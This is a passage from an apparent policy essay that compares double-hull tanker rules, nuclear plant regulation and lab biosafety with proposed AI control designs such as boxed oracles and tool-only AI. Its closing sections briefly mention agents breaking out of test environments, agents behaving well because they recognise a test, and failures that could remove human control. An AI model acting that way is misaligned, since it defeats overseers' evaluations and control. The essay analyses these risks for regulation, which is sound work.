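The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers trading to the United States to have double hulls. A double-hulled ship has a second steel wall inside the first, so a rock or another ship has to break through both before oil escapes.

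Oil & Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Double Bottoms* explained that the oil industry had asked Congress to wait for an expert study of tanker designs. The study appeared in March 1991, seven months after the law passed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991), it compared 17 designs and found that none was best in every accident, but that the double hull was among those offering the best value. Congress had chosen a good design, but it had also closed the American market to others. The international rules that followed allow alternatives that give equivalent protection.

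The best account of the cost is the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). It found that a double hull added 9–17% to the price of a tanker and 5–13% to its operating costs. Oil & Gas Journal's *Veritas Cites Value of Double Sides, Bottoms* gives a similar estimate of 8–15% for construction. For the largest common class of tanker, the Council's figures were:

| Cost | Single hull | Double hull | Difference |
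| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | $70 million | $80.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Operation, per year | $5.85 million | $6.14 million | $0.29 million |

The second hull costs a ship's owner about $0.8 million a year if the construction cost is spread over 20 years, ignoring interest. The Council put the cost for the world's fleet at $1.5 billion a year, or about 10 cents per barrel transported. The cost premium on the ship itself is close to Christiano's 10% threshold for a gap that society could probably handle, but the premium on oil at $20 a barrel is only about half a percent.

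Few owners would have paid even this much voluntarily. Between 1992 and 1995, freight rates averaged about 60% of what an owner needed to earn a normal return on a new tanker. Shipbrokers told the Council that customers would choose a better ship at the same price, but wouldn't confirm that customers paid extra for one.

The 1990 law also increased liability for spills. A study of 14,000 charters found that tankers bound for the United States earned more after the law passed. In one size class, single-hulled ships on American routes earned 16–20% more than those going elsewhere. The Council thought the premium might mainly reflect liability. If so, customers were paying owners to accept the legal risk without requiring a safer hull. The study ended in June 1993, which may have been too soon to see owners change their ships.

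The United States could enforce the hull requirement by turning ships away from its ports, so it didn't need authority over foreign shipyards. Inspectors could check a ship's plans and enter the space between its hulls. An owner ordering a ship for 20 years of service also had good reason to preserve access to the American market. Foreign ships couldn't compete on routes between American ports, because another law reserves that trade for ships built, owned and crewed in the United States, according to National Academies Press' *Domestic (Jones Act) Tanker Trade*.

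The American law didn't make anyone scrap a single-hulled tanker, so owners could use theirs on other routes. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted its own requirements for new and existing tankers in 1992. These let some older tankers sail until they were 30 if they carried about 8% less oil, so that the pressure of the sea would hold the oil in after a puncture. The American law set a stricter age limit of 25 but exempted ships unloading offshore until 2015. Spills off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002 led governments to speed up the international timetable, so access to American ports was only part of the reason double hulls spread.

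Double hulls remained costly. Petroleum News quotes the US Maritime Administration's complaint that double-hulled ships carry thousands of extra tons of steel, burn more fuel and are expensive to protect from corrosion. The Council's estimate of 10 cents was lower than a 1991 estimate of 16 cents, but this is poor evidence that shipbuilders were getting better at making double hulls, because the earlier study covered only shipments to the United States and used the higher prices of its time.

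### Nuclear power and the price of safety

The nuclear case is harder to interpret because the industry failed for several reasons at once. A utility needed a federal licence to build a reactor, and inspectors checked the design, the materials and the work. Regulators also added requirements while plants were under construction. After a fire in 1975 damaged control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for instance, they demanded better protection for backup systems, so a company that had already installed its cables might have to move them.

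The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, blamed these changes for most of the rise in costs. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he reported that one utility, Commonwealth Edison, completed reactors for $146 per kilowatt of capacity in 1970–71 and $1,880 in 1985–87. General prices nearly tripled over that period, so the real cost rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. Cohen found that new requirements in the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant by 41% and the concrete by 27%, and that delays and changes to half-finished work added much more to the cost.

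Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest on a plant that isn't yet selling electricity. A utility that borrows $4 billion at 10%, in even amounts over five years of construction, owes about $5.2 billion when the plant opens. If construction takes 12 years, it owes about $7.7 billion for the same plant.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found less evidence that regulation was to blame for rising costs. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. The two explanations overlap, since a new rule can create more work for supervisors,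 and nobody can cleanly separate the cost of that work from the cost of poor management.

Researchers also dispute comparisons between countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) examined 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many places than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, where the industry repeatedly built similar designs. Critics, including Jonathan Koomey, objected that the figures leave out interest during construction and that nobody had independently audited the Korean data.

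Safety rules also don't fully explain the lack of new plants. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors. Stricter rules probably made these decisions easier, but a utility that expected to need less power had reason to cancel anyway.

### What separated the outcomes

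In all three cases, the safe design still did the job. The disabled bacteria copied DNA, the double-hulled tankers delivered oil and the nuclear plants generated electricity. So this condition can't explain why the outcomes differed, but it may be the hardest for the AI designs to meet.

Whether the regulator controlled the market explains more. Any ship carrying oil from the Persian Gulf to Texas had to use an American port, so every competing ship faced the same hull requirement. Nuclear rules covered every reactor builder but not coal, the industry's main competitor. A utility could avoid the nuclear regulator by building a coal plant, which had its own pollution rules but didn't need a reactor's safety systems. NIH controlled grants that most of the affected scientists needed, but it couldn't compel private laboratories to comply.

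Compliance was visible in both shipping and nuclear power, so visibility wasn't enough by itself to make costly safe designs viable. An inspector could easily confirm that a tanker had two hulls, but a nuclear inspector might need records for thousands of welds and components. Each extra record took staff time and could delay the plant.

A falling cost matters most when the initial cost is high. The second hull on oil tankers stayed affordable without getting much cheaper. Biologists' costs fell because they moved to easier strains and NIH relaxed its rules. By contrast, later American nuclear plants often cost more to build than earlier ones.

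The cases also suggest that the timing of rule changes matters. NIH couldn't change its guidelines quickly enough when the evidence changed, while nuclear regulators sometimes changed their rules after companies had poured the concrete. The tanker rules set dates years in advance, which gave owners time to earn back much of the cost of their existing ships. An AI rule would need a regular procedure for revision, with enough notice for developers to change a system before training it.

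### Applying the conditions to AI

The four conditions give each design a different set of problems:

| Design | Does it still do the job? | Does the regulator control the market? | Is compliance visible? | Will the cost fall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxed oracle | For mathematics and slow research, but poorly for software development | Over domestic sales, but not foreign or downloaded models | The network connection is, but the use of answers isn't | Automation could help, but human reading stays expensive |
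| Fully verified system | For narrow products only | Strongest where it controls access to infrastructure | Yes, if the proof covers the software in use | Probably for proofs, less so for specifications |
| Tool-only AI | For advice, but not unattended work | Over domestic sales, but users can build agents themselves | Poorly, because a tool and an agent can share a model | The lost tasks remain lost |

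A verified firewall for a power grid is the closest match to the double hull. A government could bar operators from connecting a control system without one, much as the United States refuses entry to single-hulled tankers. Suppliers would have to comply wherever they were based. If a proof added $20 million to the cost of a firewall and the supplier sold 10,000 of them, each would cost $2,000 more, which is little compared with the cost of a blackout. This kind of purchase condition would not help a company that sold general-purpose chatbots, because nobody could write the specification.

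The boxed oracle's premium could come close to the tanker's only for valuable answers. If human review costs $3 per thousand words, a thousand words would have to sell for $600 for review to add just half a percent to the price. A legal opinion can cost that much, but an ordinary chatbot's reply doesn't. In industries where review costs more than the answer, customers would have a reason to look for a substitute, just as a utility does when it compares the cost of a reactor with that of a coal plant.

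Tool-only AI most resembles nuclear power in this respect. A rule that made every chatbot company remove its agents would not cover customers who ran open-weight agents, just as reactor rules did not cover coal. The rule would have to cover those agents too, but officials can't stop downloads at a port as they can physical goods. Some limits on agents might still last without much enforcement, as the bacteria's missing nutrients did. For example, having an agent work on a test copy of a company's files protects the public from some accidents and the company from losing its work.

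### Where the comparison fails

A tanker's hull stays the same between inspections, but an operator can connect a boxed oracle to a network or put a tool AI in an agent loop within minutes. AI inspectors would therefore need records and monitoring more like those of a nuclear plant than those of a ship.

A shipowner also couldn't gain a decisive lead by using a single hull. It would save about $0.8 million a year, so the savings would take some 85 years to pay for another $70 million tanker. The cheaper ship couldn't help its owner design a better one, but an AI company can use agents to speed up its own research. In Gan's model, arriving earlier improves the company's chance of winning the market. A little cheating can therefore be much more valuable in AI than in shipping.

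The older industries could also learn from tests and accidents. Scientists could feed disabled bacteria to rats and check whether any survived, and governments tightened the timetable for phasing out single-hull tankers after each major spill. AI developers can learn from limited failures too, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment. But a capable agent might behave well because it recognised the test, and if a failure permanently removed human control, nobody could correct the safety rules afterwards.

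The United States allowed some single-hulled tankers to keep trading for 25 years after it passed its law requiring double hulls. AI companies can replace software much faster than shipowners can replace a fleet, so a design rule wouldn't need such a long transition. Unlike a scrapped tanker, however, a banned open-weight model can return to use if anyone has kept a copy.
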